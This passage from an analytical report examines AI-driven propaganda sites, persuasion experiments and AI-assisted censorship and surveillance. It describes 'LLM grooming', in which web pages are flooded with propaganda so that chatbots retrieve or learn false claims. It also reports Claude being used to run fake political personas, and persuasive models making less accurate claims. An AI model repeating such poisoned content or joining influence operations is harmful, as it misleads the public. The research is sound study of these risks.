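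After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues used the busier part of the earlier period as their baseline, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and including those months would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time.

The range of articles also grew. When DCWeekly only copied articles, it had to find ones that already had the right slant, and it relied on a few strongly partisan outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. A model can add the slant itself, so the site began to draw on Fox News and translated Russian state media. Notes that the model left in some articles show that the operators had asked for cynicism about NATO and a tone that favoured Republicans. The operators also had the model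 score possible source stories for importance.

Wack and colleagues tried to measure the variety by sorting the texts into 28 topics and computing the entropy of each article,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the article that belongs to topic $i$. An article on a single topic scores zero. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but this only shows that individual articles mixed more topics. A site could cover many more subjects without any rise in this number if each article kept to one of them. The change in sources is better evidence.

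To see whether readers noticed the switch, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before it and ten after. Both kinds raised agreement with the article's main claim. The copied articles persuaded slightly more, but the difference could have been chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The copied articles came from outlets with professional writers, so an outdated model had roughly matched those writers. *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* had earlier found that GPT-3 could equal real propaganda under certain conditions if a person edited the prompts or selected the output. The survey didn't measure whether DCWeekly could attract readers, because the researchers gave participants the articles.

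### Later operators chose small models or brought their own data

Within months of the exposure, new sites appeared that used the same methods, in a network researchers call CopyCop. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles published on 84 of its sites between December 2024 and December 2025. By then the operators could have rented far better models than GPT-3. Insikt Group, the research arm of a security company, concluded that the operators instead ran models from Meta's Llama 3 family on their own machines. The models it considered most likely had eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, and two of them were versions that others had retrained not to refuse requests.

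Icard and colleagues tested this by having language models rewrite the texts, since models usually change AI-written text less than human writing. All three suspected models changed the propaganda less than they changed ordinary French press articles. So did Mistral, a French open-weight model, and a model derived from it. The test therefore supports the attribution to Llama but does not rule out other models.

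The operators accepted lower quality in exchange for this independence, which meant that no company could refuse their requests or close their account. On 50 of the 84 sites, Icard and colleagues found leftovers from the model's instructions, such as claims to be an expert with 30 years of experience. The count is approximate because the researchers used an AI model to find the leftovers and did not check its results against human judgments. One article ended with a ten-point checklist that included condemning President Macron, speaking well of Putin and leaving out the names of other media. A better model would have made fewer of these slips, as would having someone read each page before publishing it, but the operators apparently didn't think polish was worth the effort.

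GoLaxy, a Chinese company, seems to have had more ambitious plans. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described about 400 pages of its leaked documents. By their account, GoLaxy's system collects social media posts, builds profiles of individuals and writes messages to send them from fake accounts. The company had gathered data on 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The system reportedly used one of DeepSeek's open-weight models. A rival could quickly get the same model but would still lack the profiles and the accounts. GoLaxy disputed the description, and the documents don't show how well the system worked.

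AI companies' reports cover operators who did use leading models. In 2025 Anthropic described an influence-for-hire service that used Claude to run over 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote comments and decided when an account should like or share a post. The accounts reached tens of thousands of real users, but nothing went viral. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user, apparently linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help, as part of an effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also blocked accounts that used ChatGPT to produce campaign material and were linked to Rybar, a pro-war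 Russian Telegram channel that already had over a million subscribers.

None of these operators seems to have needed the best model for writing. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews in Taiwan and India, supports this. It found that AI helped mainly with working across languages and formats and with evading detection, and that deception was not the main reason for using it. Deciding when to like or share a post, as Claude did, is more demanding, and a weak model might have done it badly. But the companies' reports cover only their own customers and miss operators who run Llama on their own computers, so they probably make leading models look more important to propaganda than they are.

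### Six million articles and few readers

The Pravda network has published far more than DCWeekly did. TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea, runs it, and most of its sites have "Pravda" in their addresses. The sites carry almost no original writing. Software copies posts from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translates them and publishes them. *Link by link* (2025), from ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, counted about 90 sites and more than 6 million articles. *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), from DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, gives more than 150 sites and over 80 languages. In 2024 the network published about 3.6 million articles, or nearly 10,000 a day.

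Very few people visit the sites. The English site averaged 955 unique visitors a month and the one about NATO 1,006, according to NewsGuard figures reported by United24 Media. The network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers each. According to The Geopost's *Russian propaganda network Pravda targets Albanian speaking audience*, the Albanian site published 2,699 articles in 13 months, drew 11 visits a day from searches and similar sources, and had translations that were often incomprehensible. Better translation would have removed one obstacle, but the site was also absent from Google's results and from the social networks that Albanian speakers use.

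Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) had predicted something like this in *Misinformation reloaded?* They argued that demand limits the spread of false content. A small, motivated minority reads most of it and already has more than it can read. Everybody else mostly gets news from familiar outlets, so another million false articles would go unread. They also doubted that better quality would matter much, because propagandists could already produce convincing fakes with ordinary tools and often didn't bother. They thought there was little evidence that tailoring messages to each reader has large effects, and a tailored message still has to reach its target.

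One good reply is that a flood of content can be useful without persuading anyone. Daepp and colleagues interviewed people who defend Taiwan against propaganda, and they worried less about individual lies than about operators making a narrative look more common than it is. Ukraine's Center for Strategic Communications estimates that Russian channels produce 63% of foreign content about Ukraine. However, the Center belongs to one side in the war, and the figure is for what the channels publish, which may differ greatly from what people read. Another good reply is that cheap text lets an operator cover subjects that nobody else covers, so readers who want information on them have no alternative. This matters most for chatbots, which search the web for their users.

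### Pages written for chatbots

The Pravda network's low traffic led the American Sunlight Project, a research group, to suspect that the network's real audience was software. The group coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text so that language models will absorb or retrieve it. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers' article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, refers cautiously to "potential intent". There is firmer evidence of intent for the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under sanctions, because Bloomberg obtained 73 of its internal papers. One project, according to the Ukrainian outlet iPress, called for about 200,000 web pages for Germany, with monthly edits, to "train" six AI platforms.

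NewsGuard ran the first test of whether such websites influence chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, asked ten chatbots about false claims from the Pravda network. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* then put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeated from two cities, and found that they repeated false claims far less often. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In later tests, the think tank Demos examined claims from a sanctioned Russian outlet, as InternetUA reported, and the German broadcaster NDR analysed the German Pravda site, as reported in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026),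 commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, used only subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream media did not.

| Test | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | 33% repeated the false claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 416 from four chatbots | 5% supported the false claim, 8% cited a Pravda site |
| NDR, 2026 (in Centrum.cz) | 30 questions | Chatbots named Pravda as a source for 2 |
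| Demos, July 2026 (in InternetUA) | 3,000 from five models | About one in six supported the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | 128 each from two models | Presented the claim as true in about 20% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 34% (Mistral Large) |

Most of the spread probably comes from the choice of questions. In the study of 416 answers, nearly all citations of Pravda sites followed narrow prompts about details that no mainstream outlet had reported. The researchers took this as evidence against grooming and for "data voids", subjects that lack good sources, where the chatbot cites Pravda because it finds nothing else. But both explanations can be true, since an operator who deliberately publishes where nobody else does would produce the same pattern. That operator would need only pages that a search engine can find.

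GDI also tried blocking a list of 191 sites. This almost entirely removed them from Claude's search results, but about as many answers as before agreed with the claims, presumably because other sites carried the same stories.

The evidence that these articles enter training data is weaker than the evidence that they enter search results. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, held 37 English Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, among billions of others. The large open model that DFRLab could test, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text only up to December 2023, too early to show an effect. It could complete an RT article on supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word, but it could not reproduce articles from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 pages in the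 archive, so being in the archive is not enough for a model to memorize an article. Developers can also filter out such pages, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports doing.

### Accounts, followers and takedowns

Before language models, a large campaign needed a large staff. At its height around the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week with 400 people, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DCWeekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the period that Wack and colleagues studied. Those counts leave out the agency's much larger audience, since it also ran 470 pages, accounts and groups that reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. A model replaces much of the writing staff, but the campaign still has to find followers.

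Accounts without followers are cheap. In a Cambridge University index, the average price of passing a platform's text-message check in the year to July 2025 was about 26 cents in the United States and nearly 5 dollars in Japan. But gaining followers takes months of posts that people want to see, or money to advertise or to pay somebody who already has an audience.

Propaganda sites can also gain credibility when more reputable sites link to them. ISD found 919 outside websites that had linked to Pravda articles within a year. Of the 303 in English that it reviewed, 81% treated the article as a credible source, including pages at Politico and The Atlantic. These pages drew only about 22,000 reactions on social media in total, but search engines count links as a sign of trust, so the links may help the articles appear in later searches.

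Operations that did reach many people relied on a few invented stories and a way to spread them. DFRLab reported in July 2026 that Storm-1516, the Russian operation that includes CopyCop, had reached millions of social media users with fabrications about Armenia. According to Zaikova's summary of the Bloomberg report, the Social Design Agency credited one false story, that Zelenskyy's mother had bought apartments in Dubai, with about 86 million views. The agency is a contractor with good reason to inflate that number, and views don't show whether the story changed anyone's mind. Still, even a small fraction of that figure would far exceed the traffic of the Pravda sites.

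When a platform deletes a network of accounts, the operator also loses the followers, which are the scarce part of the operation. Closing a website does less damage, since the operator can register another address and load the same articles. RT registered a substitute domain in March 2022, within days of the EU's ban, and DFRLab could still open it from EU countries in 2026. Platforms also struggle when the account is genuine. They can delete an account that poses as an American voter, but a real commentator who repeats a planted story may have broken no rule.

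Keeping fake accounts from being caught could become the part of this work where a better model helps. Platforms look for accounts that post at the same times or sound alike, so operators try to make theirs look independent. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concludes that small models on ordinary hardware can keep up a consistent persona, but that this consistency may also make the accounts easier to detect. Because platforms keep trying to catch these accounts, an operator who needs only passable articles might still want a strong model to run the accounts that share them.

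## Whether better models change more minds

DCWeekly's rewritten articles persuaded American readers about as well as the copied ones, so the outdated model behind them was good enough. We can't tell from that comparison whether a better model would have persuaded more people. Most of the experiments that test this come from a group around Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and AISI. The group tested short written messages in 2024 and later tested live conversations.

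### One message of 200 words

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 language models. Twenty-two were open-weight models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, all given the same brief training in following instructions so that they would differ mainly in size. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading commercial models of early 2024. Their developers don't publish their sizes, so the team assumed 300 billion parameters, a deliberately low guess.

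Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college or requiring people to work to receive Medicaid. The team recruited 25,982 American adults. Three quarters read one of the AI messages, a twentieth read a message written by human researchers, and a fifth read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about their support for the position, on a scale from 0 to 100. A message's effect is the average support among its readers minus the average among people who read nothing.

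A model of average size, which the paper gives as 37.9 billion parameters, moved readers by 5.77 points, and each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of size added 1.26. For a model with $N$ billion parameters, the fitted curve is therefore

$$E(N) = 5.77 + 1.26 \,\ln\!\left(\frac{N}{37.9}\right)$$

| Parameters (billions) | Predicted effect (points) | Gain over the row above | Gain per extra billion parameters |
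|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | | |
| 30 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 0.11 |
| 300 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 0.011 |
| 3,000 (beyond the data) | 11.3 | 2.9 | 0.001 |

"Logarithmic" means that every tenfold increase in model size brings the same gain, here 2.9 points, or about a third of the whole effect of a 300-billion-parameter model. The gain per parameter shrinks quickly, but the curve never goes flat, so anyone who can afford to keep building larger models will keep gaining. The returns diminish less than the paper's summary suggests when it describes the frontier models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size.

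The better evidence for a ceiling comes from comparing individual models. Qwen1.5-7B, with seven billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, although the logarithmic curve predicts a gap of 4.7 points. Each model wrote only 30 messages, so a smaller gap could easily have gone undetected. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones.

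The preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), reported the logarithmic curve as its main result. For the published version, the team also tried four other shapes, and an S-shaped curve that levels off fitted best. The S-shaped curve predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by less than a point, and that one with 30 trillion would beat it by 1.25 points. The logarithmic curve predicts 2.9 and 5.8 points. The S-shaped curve fitted modestly better, with an average prediction error of 1.40 compared with 1.47 for the logarithmic curve, and the team had not planned the comparison in advance.

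Larger models may have been more persuasive because they more reliably completed the basic task. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that met no more than two of these conditions on average persuaded nobody. After the team adjusted for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness, and the frontier models already had perfect scores. The scores were not randomly assigned, so they could reflect some other difference between the models. But the pattern is what one would expect if writing a persuasive short political message requires some minimum capability, and capability much beyond that adds little.

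### What made conversations more persuasive

A model's quality can matter more in a conversation than in a single message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models that tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than a written message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but their experiments were smaller.

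The team varied several things at random, which allowed it to separate their effects.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training open-weight models to imitate successful conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
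| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

Larger models were still more persuasive, but some cheaper changes helped more than size did. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, the team found no reliable relation between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, which probably took several times as much compute, moved them by 10.5. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the curve predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. So even if making models larger eventually stops making them more persuasive, improving their quality may still help, and the company with the best training methods could keep an advantage that can't be seen from the size of its models.

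Knowing a person's initial opinion added little, even when combined with their age, politics and education. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had earlier found no significant difference in persuasiveness between tailored and untailored messages from GPT-4. Detailed files on every voter therefore help a campaign less in conversation than people often assume, though they would still help it find the voters.

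Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat a frontier model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The small model was Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, which can run on a laptop. It drafted 12 replies at each turn, and a separate scoring model picked the one predicted to change the person's mind most. The team thinks the method could do better, because every draft at a given turn followed the same instructions.

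This needed more than a laptop, however. The scoring model was a version of GPT-4o, which the team trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations with known results. A propagandist would have to pay tens of thousands of people to talk to a chatbot and report their opinions, then train a substitute on that data. The data is probably harder to get than the model. AISI does not let Hackenburg's group share most of the transcripts from a later study, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. The small model also matched only the older GPT-4o, which was about three points behind the newer one.

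Methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The models persuaded best when they filled their replies with checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The scoring method also made the open-weight models slightly less accurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. It seems more likely that a model runs out of good claims when it has to make many.

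*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans. In one experiment, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign video. The chatbots had more time with each person, since the conversations lasted about seven exchanges and the video a minute at most. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok 4 was the least, although its developer, xAI, had reported that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 on a broad expert-level exam.

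Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not test an older model themselves but compared their results with a previous study, in which an older model was only as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Grok's position suggests that general capability is a poor guide to persuasiveness among leading models. The instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. Telling GPT-5 to rely on information, the best approach in the British experiments, cut its effect from 20 points to 11, while the same instructions made Claude more persuasive. A user who can test instructions on real people may therefore do better with an ordinary model than a careless user does with the best one.

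### Debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had a record of persuading others. Members of the public discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with either a person or an AI model, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, got about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000.

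| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI conversations from their own experiment, so its two figures add up to slightly more than those in the other rows. The 43 coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them how much each conversation had moved the other person and what the AI would have written instead. They improved by a point, which could have been chance. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

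The team then limited the AI to about the same reply length and speed as the debaters. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of people and AI models that the team compared, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. That link is a correlation, and the limits changed both the length of the replies and the wait between them, but both results suggest that AI is more persuasive because it says more.

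In another experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children tried to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. They raised donations by 6.6 pence on average over the control group, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence. Measuring donations was useful because the same team's *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) had suggested that effects on opinions and on actions can be unrelated. But people were giving away at most a pound they had just received, so the result is weak evidence about votes.

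These results don't compare strong models with weak ones. All six models were commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main results pool them, and the team did not test a small open-weight model. Hackenburg and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best, but they compared it only with other leading systems.

The results show that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people, at least in conversations. In 2024, when no model's message significantly beat a human one, skilled human persuasion looked like a plausible limit. But the results don't show that persuasion keeps rising with the quality of the model. If anything, the debaters' tie with the slowed-down AI suggests that a frontier model's individual replies were no better than a good debater's, and that the volume of text made the difference. Cheap models can also write 300 words in seconds, but it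 is unclear whether they can include as many relevant claims. A small model with a scoring system might do as well against the debaters as Claude did, or it might lose to them. Comparing Llama's 9 points in the earlier study with the debaters' 8.3 to settle this would be misleading, because the issues and the control groups were different.

### Months later, and without payment

Opinion shifts measured in a survey may fade before an election. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study kept between 36% and 42% of the shift. In September 2026 the team followed up with participants in the debater and canvasser experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which the team could not distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A two-point shift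 that lasts for months after one fifteen-minute conversation is still impressive, and a campaign could reduce the fading by holding the conversation the week before the vote. But the AI's advantage over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points, about a quarter of its original size.

Participants in all these experiments were also paid. In the 2025 study they could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but most went on for much longer, which suggests that some people find arguing with a chatbot interesting. However, they had already signed up to take surveys. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an earlier study by Chen, Kalla and others, the researchers kept participants on the chatbot's page for at least 30 seconds, whereas a real voter can close the window at once. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey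 by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, that study estimated that a chatbot persuades about as well per person as a video advertisement, but can't compete with broadcasting because getting voters to talk to it costs too much.

Persuasive conversations would barely move an electorate if few voters had them. Suppose a campaign gets one voter in fifty to have a full conversation, and 1.9 points of the effect remain on polling day. Average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.04 points. If a better model raised the lasting effect by half, the average would move by 0.06 points, but the campaign would get the same result by reaching three voters in a hundred with its existing model. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about online content in general, where audience size varies far more than the persuasiveness of each item. Most propaganda sites also lacked reach.

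Some people do talk to AI about politics without being paid to. Campaigns now reportedly use models to answer voters' text messages, and hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them to ask about politics. Unlike the campaigns, chatbot companies don't have to find an audience. This gives them a possible source of influence that a rival with an equally persuasive model but no audience would lack.

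### When both campaigns have a chatbot

In politics, opposing sides compete to persuade people, but each participant in these experiments heard only one persuader, with nobody arguing the opposite case afterward. Hackenburg and colleagues discuss what happens when both sides have AI but did not test it, so we can only infer the likely result.

If two campaigns reach the same voters with chatbots, most of the effect should cancel out, leaving the difference between the models. By the 2025 estimate, a campaign whose model took ten times as much compute to train would lead by about 1.6 points right after the conversations. If that lead faded like the effects in the 2026 follow-up, about a quarter of a point would be left by the next year. These estimates measure opinions rather than votes, and a voter who hears both cases may react differently from one who hears only one. Still, the lead is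 small compared with the gain from being the only side with a chatbot, so the largest advantage probably goes to whichever campaign starts first, and lasts until its opponent does the same. In a very close election, though, even a small lead could matter.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, every model moved people much more when it argued for the more liberal position. This could reflect the models, the two issues, or the people who take online surveys. If it is the models, opposing campaigns could get different amounts of persuasion from the same chatbot.

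Two rivals with equal access also depend on the same few suppliers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could favor one side by deciding which positions its model will argue for. In the experiments, nearly every model argued whichever side the researchers assigned. If companies become stricter, a campaign can switch to an open-weight model. With some work on the model's instructions, the campaign would probably lose only a few points of persuasion per conversation, though it would still need voters who are willing to talk to the model.

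## Sorting posts, calls and faces for police and censors

A campaign's chatbot can only work on voters who agree to talk to it, but police and censors don't need anyone's agreement if they can get hold of what people write and say to each other. Their difficulty has always been that a large population produces far more in a day than officials can read. Software that reads it for them removes much of this difficulty.

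### How triage works

*Triage* means sorting a large amount of material so that people look at only a small part of it. An agency first collects posts from a platform, calls from a phone company or pictures from cameras. Software then transcribes speech and translates foreign languages, if the AI model needs that. The model scores each item, for example on how likely a post is to be calling for a protest, and passes on everything above a cut-off the agency has chosen. People review those items, and somebody then acts by deleting the post, questioning its author, cancelling a visa or making an arrest.

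A lower cut-off misses fewer wanted posts but sends reviewers more harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose people publish 100 million posts a day, the police want to find 1,000 of them, and a reviewer can check 500 a day.

| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wanted posts caught | 80% | 95% |
| Share of harmless posts flagged by mistake | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Wanted posts caught | 800 | 950 |
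| Harmless posts flagged | about 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| All flagged posts | about 100,800 | about 10,950 |
| Reviewers needed | 202 | 22 |
| Wanted posts per reviewer per day | 4 | 43 |

With $N$ posts, of which $W$ are wanted, a catch rate $c$, a false alarm rate $f$ and $k$ posts per reviewer, the number of reviewers is

$$R = \frac{cW + f(N - W)}{k}$$

Because $W$ is much smaller than $N$, the second term dominates, and the agency's workload depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. Even with the better model, ten of every eleven flagged posts are false alarms.

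Extra reviewers can make up for much of the difference in quality. The weaker model needs 180 more of them, which is few for a large state. China's "public opinion monitoring" industry employs tens of thousands of people, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). But reviewers can't find the 200 wanted posts that the weaker model never flagged. To catch 950 wanted posts with that model, the police would have to lower its cut-off for flagging. If this raised the false alarm rate to 1%, they would need about 2,000 reviewers.

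Using two models may be cheaper. An agency can run its own small model on all 100 million posts and rent a much better one to check only the 100,800 that are flagged. Zouhar's team paid about 20 cents per thousand short texts in the translation tests described earlier. At that price, reading the flagged posts would cost about 20 dollars a day, compared with 20,000 dollars for all of them. If the second model removes nine tenths of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the wanted posts, 22 reviewers are again enough, though they see 760 wanted posts instead of 950.

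A state that does not mind punishing the innocent can skip review, though how well this works depends on the punishment. If a censor deletes every post that the weaker model flags, one harmless post in a thousand disappears, and most users would rarely notice. The censor may even welcome some wrongful deletions, since they make people more cautious. But police could not arrest 100,000 people a day, so to make arrests they need either a better model or more reviewers.

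The weaker model is good enough for police who look for people instead of posts. It would flag someone who writes ten harmless posts a day about four times a year, and someone who writes one wanted post a day about 292 times. Counting flags per person separates the two easily, even though the model is wrong about nearly every post it flags. This assumes that its mistakes are random. A model that consistently misreads a dialect or a community's slang would put harmless people from that community on the police's list.

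### A Chinese data set for censorship

In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese data set of 133,000 examples for a language model to judge. It came with instructions for classifying and ranking sensitive content, and its main purpose seems to have been sorting posts that bear on public opinion. Military movements, exercises and weapons were major targets, as were subjects likely to cause unrest. In one post, a business owner complained that corrupt local police were extorting money from entrepreneurs.

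A list of banned words would probably miss that post, because a complaint about the local police might not contain any of them. The software has to recognise what the post is about. That is probably the minimum ability this kind of censorship needs, and models have had it for some years. In 2023, the operators of DCWeekly were already using a model of roughly GPT-3's generation to score news stories for importance.

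It remains unclear who built the Chinese system, which model it used and how often it was wrong. Another agency could make a similar data set fairly easily, since one person could label 133,000 examples in about 266 working days at 500 a day. The agency would find it much harder to get the Chinese state's power over the platforms, which lets the state see posts and have them removed.

Censorship is also partly a contest with internet users, who in China have long used puns and sound-alike characters to get past filters. Global Voices describes Chinese developers training chatbots to censor their own answers. A chatbot that won't discuss a subject saves censors some of the work of finding posts about it later.

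### Intercepted calls in Arabic

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's surveillance and cyber warfare unit, used data that it could not have bought from an AI company. +972 Magazine, which investigated the project with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported in *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* that the unit was training a language model on millions of intercepted conversations. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the findings, these were phone calls and text messages, and the model was meant to understand Palestinian and Lebanese Arabic. A former official who said he had overseen the work told a conference that his team had tried to gather all the Arabic data the Israeli state had ever held.

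General-purpose models learn mostly from written text, which contains little of how people talk on the phone in a local dialect. Machine translation is also weak on recorded speech and dialects. An agency with enough intercepted calls can remove this weakness for the one dialect it cares about by training on them, without having the best model overall.

Unlike the filter in the invented example, the tool the unit wanted was a chatbot that could answer questions about the people it monitors. When a filter raises a false alarm, the reviewer can see the mistake by reading the post. A chatbot may attribute a remark to someone who never made it, and an officer who trusts the answer may not listen to the call. *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) cites experts who say such systems are prone to mistakes and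 can worsen bias. Outsiders cannot measure how often this one is wrong.

Unit 8200 also relied on an American supplier, Microsoft, which cut off the unit's access to some services in September 2025, according to Guardian coverage excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). The unit had been using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' calls from Gaza and the West Bank, from a system that collected millions of calls a day. Microsoft said this broke its terms of service. Several other companies sell storage, and an army can buy its own servers, so the refusal probably caused delay and expense without preventing the unit from keeping the recordings.

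### Visa holders and foreign students

A government that controls something people want can make them hand over the data. The United States has asked most visa applicants to list their social media accounts since 2019. In March 2025, press reports described a plan to use AI to find foreign students who appeared to support Hamas. In June the State Department told applicants for student visas to make their listed accounts public, and in August it said it was continuously checking all 55 million people with valid visas.

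The department has disclosed little about the software or its errors. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, a single check of 55 million people would produce 55,000 false alarms. Officials could review that many files in a few months, but they have less reason to be careful than a prosecutor, because they can revoke a visa without proving anything to a jury.

Screening can go badly wrong without any advanced AI. In the spring of 2025, immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime index, which an official later testified produced about 6,400 matches. The government terminated the student records of thousands of people, including some who had only a minor offence or whose charges had been dismissed. It restored the records after students sued across the country. An official who read the files would have been able to tell a traffic offence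 from a serious crime, and a better model might have too.

### Face recognition and lookalikes

Police mainly use face recognition to search a database for the faces most similar to a picture of an unknown person. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests these programs. In its 2018 results, the best ones failed to find the right person among 26.6 million photographs in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. In 2019 NIST found that many programs comparing two photographs falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The differences were much smaller for some of the most accurate programs.

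How accurate a police force's face recognition needs to be depends on the size of its database. Suppose a program mistakes one stranger for another once in a million comparisons. A search of 100,000 faces then produces a false match about one time in ten, while a search of 100 million produces about a hundred false matches, so a town's police could stop paying for improvements long before a national police force could.

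Poor pictures and careless police work can still lead to the arrest of an innocent person. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches after software matched a blurry image from a shop camera with his old driving licence photograph. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. In both cases a witness had picked the suspect from a photo line-up, but this added little evidence because the software had chosen someone who resembled the culprit. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that its officers would not make arrests based only on a face recognition result, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

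### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company that makes a model may object to how a government might use it, as Anthropic did in a 2026 dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

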